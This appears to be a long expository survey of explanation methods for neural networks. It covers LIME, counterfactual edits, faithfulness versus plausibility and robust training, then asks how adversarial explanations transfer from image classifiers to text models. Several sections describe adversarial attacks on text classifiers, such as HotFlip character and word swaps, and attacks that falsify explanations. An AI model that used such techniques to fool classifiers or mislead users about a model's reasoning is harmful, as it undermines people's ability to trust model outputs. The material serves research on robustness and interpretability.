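# Transferring adversarial and natural language explanations from image models to text models

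## Explaining image models and text models

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program gives mostly right answers on a set of examples. Nobody writes down the rule the network follows, and reading the weights seldom reveals it. Researchers use explanation methods to try to recover part of that rule, usually for one answer at a time. They developed many of these methods on networks that recognise images and later tried to apply them to networks that read and write text. Two approaches are particularly difficult to transfer: altering an input until the answer changes, and having a system state its reasons in words.

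*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced an explanation method called LIME, describes an image classifier deliberately built to fail. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, in this case "wolf" or "husky". The researchers trained it on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. It labelled a husky photographed in snow as a wolf. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

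In the other mistake, a sentiment classifier described in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) labels the sentence "Really good movie" negative. The classifier adds up one learned weight for each word and labels a review positive if the total is above zero. "Good" has a weight of +0.231 and "movie" a weight of −0.236, so the two together come to −0.005. The weight for "movie" is negative because the word tends to appear with low ratings in the training data, while "film" tends to appear with high ones. A classifier for book reviews similarly gave "free" a weight of −1.41, because reviewers often complained about free books. When the researchers minimally edited 500 of these reviews to reverse their sentiment, accuracy fell from 88.8% to 51.4%, about the same as guessing.

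Both classifiers relied on something that accompanied the right answer in training but has no real bearing on it. The cause is easy to establish in these two cases because the researchers planted the snow and the sentiment classifier is small enough to read its weights. In larger networks, the weights are too hard to read and nobody has planted the pattern, and finding a pattern in the training data does not prove that a network uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, give an example from a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The odds of the label "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. To test which of these patterns a model depends on, they edited each one out of the text while keeping the meaning, and measured whether the model's probability for the associated label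 fell. They confirmed nine of ten candidate patterns for BERT, a widely used text network from 2018, and six for its successor RoBERTa. They confirmed none for sentiment, so the "movie" mistake is probably not typical of more recent sentiment classifiers.

### How images and text become numbers

An image enters a network as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the intensity of red, green and blue. One network in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, by Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019), takes photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. Image files usually store each intensity as one of 256 levels. On a scale from 0 to 1, neighbouring levels are about 0.004 apart, too little for the eye to notice. The numbers can therefore be treated as continuous, and changing them slightly still produces a picture.

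Text models process their input differently, as Serret (2026) explains in *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms*. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Each token's position in that list corresponds to a row in a large table. The row is the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the model. Training sets these numbers along with the rest of the weights. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to *Words as Difference Makers* (2026). Serret gives about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 70B, with 8,192 numbers in each embedding, and about 262,000 tokens for Gemma 3 27B, with 5,376 numbers in each.

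After the embedding lookup, a text network does the same sort of arithmetic as an image network, but its possible inputs are more limited. Only about 128,000 points in Llama 3's 8,192-dimensional embedding space correspond to tokens, and the point halfway between "movie" and "film" is very likely not one of them.

A language model is a network that takes a sequence of tokens and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) describes how embeddings pass through a stack of layers to produce one score per possible next token. To write a text, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. Formally, the model is a classifier with one class for each token in the vocabulary. Unlike a sentiment classifier, which gives one answer, it gives a long sequence of answers, and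 parts of that sequence can be about its earlier answers.

Many explanation methods use the gradient, the rate at which a model's output changes as each input number changes. The sentiment classifier's gradient is simple enough to calculate by hand. The input has one number per vocabulary word, 1 if the word is present and 0 if not. If z is the sum of the weights of the words present, the probability of "positive" is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the gradient for a word with weight w is w × p × (1 − p). When only "good" and "movie" are present, p is about 0.499, and the gradient is roughly +0.058 for "good" and −0.059 for "movie". A deep network has no such short formula, but backpropagation, the algorithm also used to train it, computes the gradient for all the inputs in a single backward pass.

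When an input changes slightly, the change in output is approximately the sum of each input number's gradient times its change. This is why alterations too faint to see can change an image classifier's answer. Image classifiers typically produce a score for each class and turn the scores into probabilities by dividing e^score by the sum of e^score over all classes. Woods and colleagues work through a case with 1,000 classes, of which 999 have a score of 0. A score of 10 for the remaining class gives 95.7% confidence, and a score of 3.8 gives 4.3%, so the score must fall by 6.2. If the average size of the gradient is 0.01, each of the 150,528 input numbers needs to move by only about 0.004, or one brightness level, in the direction that lowers the score. The calculation holds only near the original input, because the gradient changes as the input moves.

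### Three forms of explanation

A heat map shows how much each pixel or word influenced the model's answer. LIME makes one by cutting a photograph into patches, hiding different selections of them and recording how the classifier's output changes. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results and displays the patches with the largest weights. For the husky, these are patches of snow. In the 2016 experiment, before seeing any explanation, 12 of 27 graduate students suggested that the classifier might be using snow or the background, and 25 did after seeing explanations.

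For text, the printed weights of "good" and "movie" are already a small heat map. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls such explanations highlights and points out that scores for single words cannot show that two words mattered only in combination. Some newer methods therefore score pairs of words or phrases. Heat maps of images are also limited because they mark a region without showing what about it mattered, such as the colour or texture of the snow.

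Altering an input can show what would have to be different for a model's answer to change. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) introduces the idea with a hiring study. Researchers sent faculty members identical résumés for a laboratory post, some under the name John and some under Jennifer, and the faculty favoured John. Since nothing else differed, the name must have made the difference. The same reasoning applies to "Really good movie". Replacing "movie" with "film" should make the classifier answer "positive", because "film" goes with high ratings in its training data. A small, meaningful change of this kind is called a counterfactual edit. With images, one can replace the background or, as Woods and colleagues do, use the gradient to choose the change. Each edit tests only the change somebody made, and other changes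 might have flipped the answer just as well.

A natural language explanation is a statement in words, such as "This is a wolf, because there is snow on the ground." Neither of the two classifiers can produce one. That requires a second component that generates text, or a model that already writes text, such as a language model. Sun's survey of the field distinguishes systems that answer first and explain afterwards, systems that write the explanation first and base the answer on it, and systems that produce both together. Words can express things that no heat map can, such as a comparison, a general rule or a fact absent from the input, but they can also describe the model incorrectly.

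### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the sentence about the husky read, "This is a wolf, because it has a thick grey coat." Many people would find that reason sensible, but it is false, since the classifier gave the same answers regardless of the animal's colour. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its answer. They worry that a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, may rely on reasoning the model did not use.

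Such explanations can arise when developers train a text generator on explanations that people wrote. The generator learns to produce what people would write, and nothing in that training ties its sentences to the classifier's computation. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) extends this concern to large language models, arguing that training on human preferences may make their explanations of their own answers less faithful.

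Heat maps can mislead in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg invent a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to rely on the answers with the nicer-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve. Yet every heat map would be false, because the highlighted tokens had nothing to do with the answer. So an explanation can be useful without being faithful, and an improvement in users' performance cannot settle whether it is. Asking people to rate explanations does not settle it either: if they already knew how the model worked, they would not need the explanation. (Whether people's trust rises and falls with a model's actual reliability is a further question again.)

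Woods and colleagues may have found a real case. They trained a network to find lung nodules on a set of 247 chest X-rays and applied Grad-CAM, a method that builds heat maps from gradients at a late layer of the network. The map marked the high-contrast edge of a nodule, which is a reasonable place to look. They then computed a faint alteration to the image that changed the network's answer, and most of the alteration lay outside the area the map had marked. They concluded that the map did not reliably show what determined the output. This inference is weaker than in the husky case, where the true cause was known. The network may well respond to the edge of a nodule and also be sensitive to noise elsewhere, in which case the alteration would reveal only the sensitivity to noise.

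Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation of a large model can be perfectly faithful, because explanations simplify. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs. This standard seems more useful, although they leave open how to measure it.

### Two uses of "adversarial"

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, usually slightly, so that a model changes its answer. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, write it as x′ = x + η, where x is the original input and η is the alteration. The model answers x correctly but gives a different answer to x′. With an ordinary image classifier, η tends to look like faint noise, and a person learns little from inspecting it.

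The word "adversarial" has two uses in work on explanation, and both occur in the paper by Woods and colleagues. An adversarial explanation is an adversarial change to the input that is large and regular enough for a person to read from it what the model responds to. Getting one generally requires a robust model, meaning one whose answers change little under small changes to the input, so that an adversarial change has to be larger than faint noise. An attack on an explanation is a change to the input that alters or falsifies the explanation a method gives. For instance, someone might add invisible noise to an X-ray so that the heat map shifts from the nodule to a rib. Such an attack exploits a lack of stability. In *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021) call a method stable if it gives similar explanations for similar inputs,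 unless the difference between the inputs matters for the task.

Adversarial examples for neural networks began with image classifiers. Zhang and colleagues date the first ones for text networks several years later, to work by Jia and Liang, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020) still counted fewer studies of text than of images. The main reason is that it is technically harder to find the smallest alteration to a text that changes a model's answer. The search requires a measure of how far the altered input is from the original, and a way to reduce that distance step by step. With images, as *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) explains, one can measure the distance by subtracting pixel values and reduce it by following the gradient. With text, it is unclear how to measure the distance between two sentences, and there is no gradient with respect to a choice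 between separate tokens. People also notice a changed word, while they overlook a change of one brightness level in an image, and the new word may alter the meaning so much that a different answer is correct.

Some methods worked on text without a solution to these problems. LIME only hides parts of the input and measures how the model's output changes, which works for words as well as for patches of an image. The 2016 paper includes tests on book reviews and newsgroup posts as well as the photographs of huskies.

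## Adversarial explanations of image classifiers

The lung X-ray test described above assumes that if a heat map marks the parts of an image that determine a classifier's answer, a change that reverses the answer should fall mostly inside the marked area. Besides Grad-CAM, Woods and colleagues tried LIME, which picked out patches that made little sense to them and did not match the alteration either. The network was only moderately good at finding nodules, locating 66% of them when given five guesses per X-ray.

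The mismatch is good evidence that neither map covered everything the answer depended on, but the maps may still have been right about the original image. The network may be sensitive to noise. Also, a heat map scores only what is already in the picture, whereas an alteration can add new evidence in a different place. A fairer test would be to run the heat map method on the altered image, where the alteration certainly changed the answer, and see whether the map marks it. *Constructing adversarial examples to investigate the plausibility of explanations* (2022) takes this approach with audio and image classifiers. When Woods and colleagues trained a more robust version of the X-ray network, the change that reversed the answer was larger and more concentrated. But mismatches with Grad-CAM persisted on a robust network for everyday photographs, so sensitivity to noise probably cannot explain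 all of them.

### From attack to explanation

Their alternative was to use the alteration itself as the explanation. The algorithm keeps a running change δ, with one number for every input number, which starts at zero. It then repeats these steps, 450 times in the case of an attack:

1. Add δ to the image, cut off any values outside the permitted range, and run the model.
2. If δ does not yet satisfy a stopping rule, move it a set distance along the gradient of the chosen class's probability.
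3. If δ does satisfy the rule, record it if it is the smallest so far, and then shrink it towards zero.

Shrinking the change eventually breaks the rule, and the gradient steps resume. The change therefore moves back and forth across the boundary set by the rule, becoming more efficient as it does.

In an attack, the chosen class is the correct one, t, and the gradient steps lower its probability s_t. The search stops when s_t − max(s_j) < 0, where j runs over all the other classes, which means that some wrong class is now more probable than t. The result is the smallest change the search could find that makes the model wrong.

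An explanation uses a different rule, ‖δ‖ > ρ, which does not depend on the model's answer. The researcher picks the size ρ in advance. Size is the root-mean-square change, which is the square root of the average squared change in the input numbers. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 is the difference between an all-black and an all-white image. The result is roughly the change of size ρ that moves the chosen class's probability furthest. The search follows the gradient from one starting point, so it may miss a change that moves the probability further.

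A positive explanation raises the probability of the chosen class and a negative one lowers it. Woods and colleagues show both for a photograph of a sandwich, with ρ = 0.075, or about 19 of the 256 brightness levels. The positive explanation for "donut" added a hole along an existing wrinkle in the bun, and the negative one removed the sandwich's round outline. The positive explanation for "sandwich" exposed what looked like peppers or tomatoes and the beginnings of lettuce, and the negative one made the bun smoother and rounder. These changes may mean that the model associates "sandwich" with visible filling and a textured bun, and "donut" with a round shape.

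They also asked for a positive explanation of "horse", and the algorithm added legs and turned a textured area into a saddle. Presumably nothing in the image of the sandwich had suggested a horse. A positive explanation shows which features the model associates with a class, whether or not they affected the original answer. A negative explanation comes closer to explaining that answer, because it has to weaken evidence already in the image.

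Interpreting the explanations also takes some guesswork. In one small photograph that the model correctly labelled "cat", the positive explanation for "cat" darkened the animal's body and almost erased its face. Woods and colleagues concluded that the face had counted against the label, perhaps because it was too small for the network to recognise. That may be right, but the algorithm changed the body and the face together. To find out what the face contributed, one would have to erase only the face and run the model again.

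### Training a robust model

With an ordinary classifier, the algorithm produces noise. The researchers measured the gradients of a standard network trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Their average size was 0.051, five times the 0.01 assumed in the earlier calculation. Changes of about 0.0033 per input number, less than one brightness level, were typically enough to put a wrong class 50 percentage points ahead. Allowing a larger change does not help. Explanations for a standard network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, still looked like static at ρ = 0.15, or about 38 brightness levels.

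So Woods and colleagues changed the training. Training normally adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. They added a penalty for steep gradients:

penalty = (ψ / N) × Σ (∂y_v / ∂x_j)²

The sum runs over the N input numbers x_j, y_v is the model's score for class v before conversion to probabilities, and the constant ψ sets the weight of the penalty. Penalising all 1,000 ImageNet scores would take 1,000 extra backward passes per image, so the program draws the class v at random, which takes one extra pass per batch of images. Drawing up to eight classes made no noticeable difference. Because the penalty works on slopes, the researchers also replaced one of the network's functions, whose slope changes abruptly, with a smoother one.

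The penalty flattens the model's response at the training images themselves, but the response could still change sharply a short distance away. Adversarial training addresses this. For each training image x with correct class t, the program searches for the change δ, up to some size ε, that makes the loss L largest, and then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss on that altered image. As a formula, it seeks

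min over θ of the average of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, t)].

Woods and colleagues started from a version of adversarial training that Aleksander Madry and colleagues had developed. Woods and colleagues changed the search for adversarial images so that it turns back once the model gives a wrong answer, which concentrates training on images near the boundary between classes. In their most robust networks, half of each training batch consisted of unaltered images.

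### Measuring robustness and its cost

To compare networks, the researchers plotted accuracy against the size of the change an attacker may make. Accuracy starts at its value for unaltered images and falls as the permitted change grows, until the model does no better than a naive guess. The accuracy-robustness area is the area between this curve and the level of the naive guess. If the curve is roughly a straight line, the area is a triangle:

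area ≈ ½ × S × (A − N)

A is the accuracy on unaltered images, N is the accuracy of naive guessing (0.1 with ten equally common classes), and S is the size of change at which the model becomes useless. One of Madry's CIFAR-10 networks had A = 0.909 and S ≈ 0.03, so ½ × S × (A − N) = ½ × 0.03 × 0.809 = 0.0121. The measured area was 0.0124. Their own network had A = 0.684 and S ≈ 0.07, which gives ½ × 0.07 × 0.584 = 0.0204. The measured area was 0.0197.

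The second network has the larger area, although it is much less accurate on unaltered images. It is more accurate than the first only when the attacker can make changes larger than about 0.013, or three brightness levels. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how likely an attack is, which the area does not take into account.

| Data and training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy-robustness area |
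|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.2% | 0.0013 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training only | 87.4% | 0.0107 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient penalty only | 68.7% | 0.0151 |
| CIFAR-10, both | 68.4% | 0.0197 |
| ImageNet, standard | 65.6% | 0.0004 |
| ImageNet, gradient penalty only | 45.5% | 0.0041 |
| ImageNet, both | 42.2% | 0.0053 |

A mild penalty (ψ = 4) tripled the area to 0.0039 and did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10, which was 92.4%. The networks that gave readable explanations needed much stronger penalties, which severely reduced their accuracy. On ImageNet, the standard network classified about two in three photographs correctly, and the most robust network classified about two in five correctly.

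Woods and colleagues report an area of 0.0053 on ImageNet, 2.4 times the previous best of 0.0022. The two numbers are not strictly comparable. The earlier one came from randomised smoothing, which averages a network's predictions over many noisy copies of an image and can guarantee, with high confidence, that no change below a certain size will succeed. The newer one is based on the smallest changes that one search found, and a better search might find smaller ones.

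Even their most robust CIFAR-10 network was not very robust by human standards, because most of the smallest changes that fooled it were practically invisible. An explanation therefore needs its own stopping rule, since stopping as soon as the answer changes often leaves nothing to see. The readable picture is generally not a minimal counterfactual edit, because it shows a larger change than was needed to change the answer.

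### Why changes to robust models are readable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, had already noticed that adversarial changes to an image can be readable when the model is robust. They trained networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet, then followed the gradient much further from each image than they had during training. The resulting images often looked like members of another class when the network was adversarially trained, but like noisy versions of the original when it was a standard network. The robust networks' gradients also followed edges and other visible features of the image, unlike those of the standard networks.

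Their explanation also accounts for the lost accuracy. Suppose one feature of the input agrees with the correct label 95% of the time, and a great many others agree with it only slightly more often than not. A classifier that averages the weak features is more than 99% accurate, but an attacker can make it almost always wrong by shifting each of them slightly in the wrong direction. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, with these data, any classifier that errs on a fraction d of unaltered inputs has an accuracy of at most 19d under such an attack. A classifier that is 99% accurate on unaltered inputs is therefore at most 19% accurate under attack, while one that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

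Adversarial training pushes a network towards the second kind of classifier. The network has to ignore patterns that tiny changes can reverse, most of which people cannot see. The patterns it still uses are more visible, so changes to them are easier to interpret. The researchers proved the conflict only for an artificial data set, and say it may also exist in real images. They also found that adversarial training could improve accuracy when training images were scarce.

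This creates a problem for adversarial explanations. The weak features are real evidence, and an accurate standard network probably uses them. Retraining the network to ignore them produces a different network, and the readable picture explains only the retrained one. If a hospital uses the accurate version, an explanation of the robust version may be false of the system in use. The hospital could use the robust network for both prediction and explanation, but that network would make more errors.

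Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021), tested whether large gradients mark the relevant pixels. They ranked each image's pixels by gradient size, then trained one new network on images with all but a top fraction blanked out, and another on images with all but a bottom fraction blanked out. If large gradients mark relevant features, the network trained on the top pixels should be more accurate. When the gradients came from standard networks on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the network trained on the bottom pixels was more accurate whenever less than 40% of the pixels were kept. When the gradients came from robust networks, the top pixels were more useful. The top pixels were also more useful when the gradients came from small standard networks on photographs of house numbers.

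Retraining shows which pixels are informative for a new network, which may differ from the ones the old network used. Shah and colleagues therefore built images in which the relevant part was known. Each had a handwritten 0 or 1 in one half and a meaningless square pattern in the other, with their positions chosen at random. Both standard and robust networks classified 99.99% of the images correctly, and blanking out the square pattern almost never changed an answer. Yet the standard networks' gradients marked both halves, while the robust networks' gradients marked only the digit. When the digit always appeared in the top half, the standard networks' gradients marked only the digit too. The researchers inferred that these gradients also mark places where the evidence would be in other images, and called this feature leakage. They proved that it happens in a simplified case, but did not establish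 how adversarial training prevents it.

Later work mostly supports the link between robustness and readable gradients. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), the gradients of adversarially trained face recognition models traced the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face. The study examines attacks that use gradients to reconstruct a person's face from a model, so the property that makes a model easier to explain may also make it leak more private information.

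A robust model can have readable gradients and still classify images differently from people. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares the main directions of variation among natural images with those among the inputs a model assigns to a given class. The overlap was about chance level for standard models and only slightly higher for the most robust ones. An adversarial explanation changes a photograph by a limited amount, so it is probably more recognisable than most inputs the model would assign to the class.

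### Human judgement in the experiments

Woods and colleagues also used altered images to collect human labels. Their program displayed images altered so heavily that a robust model favoured a wrong class by more than 50 percentage points, and annotators said whether the original class was unchanged, no longer present or unclear. It then trained a new network on the original data plus the images marked "unchanged". Two of the researchers, Woods and Chen, supplied the labels and agreed on 68% of the 106 CIFAR-10 images that they both labelled.

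Adding 448 such images to the 50,000 in CIFAR-10 made no difference, and adding 1,331 increased the accuracy-robustness area by about 3%. The effect was larger for the chest X-rays, where adding 46 images to a training set of 199 raised the area from 0.00057 to 0.00095. When the researchers instead added 46 altered images regardless of their labels, the area was 0.00049, slightly below the original, which suggests that the labels mattered and not just the extra data. But only 48 X-rays were left for testing, and the researchers warn that the gain may be inflated.

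These experiments test whether human labels can make a network more robust, but not whether the explanations help anyone understand it. The paper presents better explanations as a way of establishing trust in fields such as medicine, but it doesn't study whether users trust the model, can predict its answers, or notice its mistakes. The closest it comes is a comparison by eye, in which the researchers used a single image and chose the most compelling picture from four networks for each of ten target classes. They preferred the same robust network seven times. They acknowledge that a study with human operators is still needed. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, a compelling picture is evidence that an explanation is plausible, but not that it is faithful.

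### Counterfactual images from generative models

Most recent work instead leaves the classifier as it is and makes the changes readable by requiring the altered image to look realistic. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, define the task as finding the image x′ closest to x that changes the classifier's answer and belongs to the set of realistic images. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) gives the example of a photo booth that rejects a customer's passport picture. A counterfactual image could show the customer what to fix.

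There is no explicit definition of the set of realistic images, so these methods rely on a generative model, usually a diffusion model. This is a network trained to remove noise from images, and it turns a noisy image into a realistic one over many small steps. DiME adds noise to the original photograph and uses the classifier's gradient to steer the denoising towards the desired class. The 2023 paper's method, ACE, passes the gradient back through the denoising steps, which suppresses much of the part that would only add noise. It then restores the original pixels wherever it can. Either method can explain an accurate standard classifier, so readable pictures don't require a less accurate classifier.

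The disadvantage is that the picture now depends on both the classifier and the diffusion model. Nothing in Woods and colleagues' method forced the pictures to look natural, so any recognisable whisker or wheel had to come from the classifier. With a diffusion model, the whisker may come from the diffusion model itself, and the classifier may have responded to something less visible that changed along with it.

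Bender and colleagues show that this is a practical problem. They trained a second network, starting from different random weights, to copy the classifier's answers, and checked whether each counterfactual image also changed the copy's answer. In one test, they added a mark resembling a copyright tag to photographs of faces so that the tag correlated with smiling. Of the counterfactual images that changed the original classifier's answer, only 12% of DiME's and 56% of ACE's also changed the copy's. On the same photographs without the tag, the figures were 91% and 98%. Realistic images can evidently still be adversarial examples, though how often varies greatly with the data.

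They call this a test of fidelity, but the term is debatable. An image that changes the original's answer but not the copy's exposes a quirk of the original, which is the model being explained. The test seems better suited to checking whether an explanation describes the model's general behaviour.

Their own method, SCE, returns to robustness by training a smoothed copy of the classifier, partly on adversarially altered images. It then changes the image along the copy's gradient until the original classifier's answer changes. In the test with the tag, all of its successful images also changed the second network's answer. That comparison may favour SCE, because SCE also searches with a copy. But the smoothing clearly matters. On a simple artificial data set, SCE changed the classifier's answer for every image with smoothing and for only 2% without it. On tissue samples, the full method succeeded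 for only 53% of images.

SCE also looks for several different explanations of the same answer by blocking changes it has already made. For a classifier that detects blond hair, it found that either darkening the hair or making the face look more masculine could change the answer. The second change shows that the classifier uses how masculine a face looks as a shortcut, which a single explanation might not have revealed.

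To measure usefulness, Bender and colleagues gave the images to a simulated user, a program that knows the true labels, and retrained the classifier on the simulated user's corrections. In the test with the tag, retraining removed 70% of the classifier's errors with SCE, 38% with ACE and 3% with DiME. They regard the simulation as a reproducible substitute for a human study. It shows that the images contain usable information, but it provides little evidence about people, who, unlike the program, can misread an image or trust it too much.

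Methods from 2026 mostly try to make the edits cleaner or reduce the computation they need. *MaskDiME* (2026) uses the classifier's gradients to decide which regions the diffusion model may alter. A faster version of DiME estimates the finished image in one step, which can make its gradients unstable. *FiRe* (2026) addresses this by using a generator that predicts clean images directly. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko et al., 2026) lets users switch named concepts on and off. On photographs of faces, it changed the classifier's answer at least as often as earlier methods, with images closer to the originals. Named concepts are easier to read than a set of altered pixels, but they may leave out a feature that nobody thought to name.

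Some of this work still uses robust networks. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses adversarially trained networks to measure how far apart two images are, so that the search favours changes a person would notice. The classifier it explains can be a separate network. *DocVCE* (2025) uses a diffusion model to explain classifiers of document images, such as scanned pages. The input is still a grid of pixels, so the method can alter a letter gradually.

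## What changes when the input is text

A scanned "a" can be turned into an "o" through a series of slightly different images, but there are no intermediate steps between two tokens. Image methods rely on taking small steps along the gradient, measuring how far an altered input is from the original, and removing parts of the input to see what they contributed, all of which are harder to do with text.

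### Swapping one token for another

The gradient shows how to alter a token's embedding, but a method that has to produce text must jump from one token's embedding to another's. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, estimated the effect of such a jump by assuming that the gradient stays the same all the way:

estimated change = (e_new − e_old) · g

Here e_old and e_new are the embeddings of the current and the new token, and g is the gradient at the current token. The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. This is a first-order estimate, which uses the slope at the starting point and ignores how the slope changes.

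The estimate saves a lot of computation. A text of 20 tokens with a vocabulary of 128,000 has about 2.56 million possible single swaps, and testing each one would take a separate run of the model. The estimate takes one forward pass and one backward pass, plus simple arithmetic to score every swap.

It can also be badly wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that an embedding consisted of a single number e, and that the model's score were f(e) = 4e − 3e². The current token is at e = 0, where the score is 0 and the gradient is 4. The vocabulary contains two other tokens:

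| Position of the new token | Estimated score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 8 | −4 |

The estimate favours the token at 2, which actually lowers the score, while the token at 0.5 would have raised it. The highest possible score is 1.33, at e = 2/3, but no token is there. With pixels, a program would get to that point by taking short steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. With tokens, it can't recompute the gradient until it has already jumped. (Some methods search the space between tokens anyway and convert the result to text at the end.)

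One remedy is to run the model on a shortlist of the swaps with the highest estimates. The search in HotFlip instead keeps several partly altered texts and recomputes the gradient for each after every swap. This worked well in attacks on a classifier that reads news reports one character at a time and sorts them into four topics. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a report about Soweto changed the classifier's answer from world news to science and technology, with 95% confidence. When the search could change up to 10% of the characters, it made the classifier give wrong answers with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of the texts. People could still read the altered reports, and their median accuracy at naming the topic was 85.7%, compared with 87.5% for the originals.

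"mooP" is no better an explanation than the static that an ordinary image classifier yields. It shows that the text classifier is fragile, but not what the classifier associates with science.

Training image models to be robust made the changes to images readable, so one might try the same with text. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained more robust text classifiers. Their attack succeeded on 98.2% of texts after standard training, 87.4% after training with noise added to the embeddings (the closest equivalent of the image method), and 69.3% after training on real character swaps. Unlike the robust image networks, the classifier trained on character swaps also made slightly fewer errors on unaltered texts (7.65% instead of 8.27%). But it was still far from robust, since the attack succeeded more than two times out of three, and the researchers did not examine whether the changes had become more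 informative to read.

### Measuring the distance between two texts

The size of a change to an image roughly indicates how visible it is, but a small change to a text can alter its meaning more than a larger one. Inserting "not" into "I am happy" reverses the meaning, whereas replacing "happy" with "not unhappy" alters more words and roughly preserves it.

Edit distance counts the characters or words inserted, deleted or replaced. It is easy to compute, but when it counts words, replacing "good" with "bad" is as large a change as replacing it with "decent". Embedding distance compares the vectors a network uses to represent two words or sentences. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. An attacker would want to preserve meaning, but there is no formula for it, so programs use the other two measures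 instead.

When Ebrahimi and colleagues moved from swapping characters to swapping whole words, they allowed a swap only if the two words had a cosine similarity above 0.8 and the same part of speech. They also excluded very common words and other forms of the same word. Under these limits, the attack succeeded on only 41 film reviews, or 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly. In one, the reviewer called *Enigma* "a good name" for such an obtuse movie, and changing "good" to "terrific" made the classifier label the review positive. This swap is a readable explanation of sorts, since it suggests that the classifier responds to "terrific" without registering that the word describes only the title. In another, the program replaced "exudes" with "infuses", which passes the similarity test but ruins the sentence.

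Ordinary embeddings are unreliable for finding synonyms because words that occur in similar sentences get similar embeddings, even if they are opposites like "good" and "bad". In *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models*, Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues (2022) tried three ways of finding synonyms. WordNet, a dictionary database, ignores context and turned "last year's taxes" into "endure year's taxes". BERT, used to fill the gap left by a word, often produced words that fitted the sentence but were unrelated to the original. Atmakuri and colleagues chose embeddings that other researchers had adjusted to keep opposites apart, which gave "resplendent" for "gorgeous".

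Even the adjusted embeddings can produce odd substitutions. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) also used them, and its program replaced "Rumsfeld" with "Clinton" in a news report. The most frequent substitution was "goldman" for "reuters" in news and "cinematographic" for "movie" in film reviews. A separate network rated the altered texts fairly similar to the originals, with cosine similarity mostly above 0.7, so a score that high evidently doesn't rule out such mistakes.

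An attack on a text classifier has to preserve the meaning of the input, but an explanation can change it. If changing "good" to "bad" reverses a sentiment classifier's answer, that is useful evidence that the classifier responds sensibly to the word "good". The change still has to be small enough to be about one thing, and the result has to be a sentence that somebody might have written.

### Removing words

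Heat maps avoid the choice of a new word by comparing the input with one in which a word is absent. The simplest method, leave-one-out, uses the probability f of the model's original answer:

importance of a word = f(whole text) − f(text without the word)

LIME removes many words at once, on average about half of them. Integrated gradients, another widely used method, starts from a supposedly neutral embedding e′, called the baseline, and moves in a straight line to the word's actual embedding e:

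score = (e − e′) × average gradient between e′ and e

The program does this for each number in the embedding and adds up the results. In the invented example above, with the baseline at 0 and the word at 2, the gradient falls steadily from 4 to −8. Its average is −2, so the score is −4, which matches the true change, unlike the first-order estimate. But most points along the line correspond to no token, and the score depends on the baseline. If the baseline were at 3, where f is −15, the same word would score +11.

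Text has no agreed baseline. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) uses the padding token, which normally fills short texts up to a common length, and *DMDIntel* (2026) uses whitespace. Others use a list of zeros or the token that marks the end of a text. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces words with a mask token and argues that this avoids unnatural inputs. The argument makes sense for BERT, which learned by predicting the words behind mask tokens. Most models that write text did not learn that way, so a mask token is probably as unnatural an input for them as any other placeholder.

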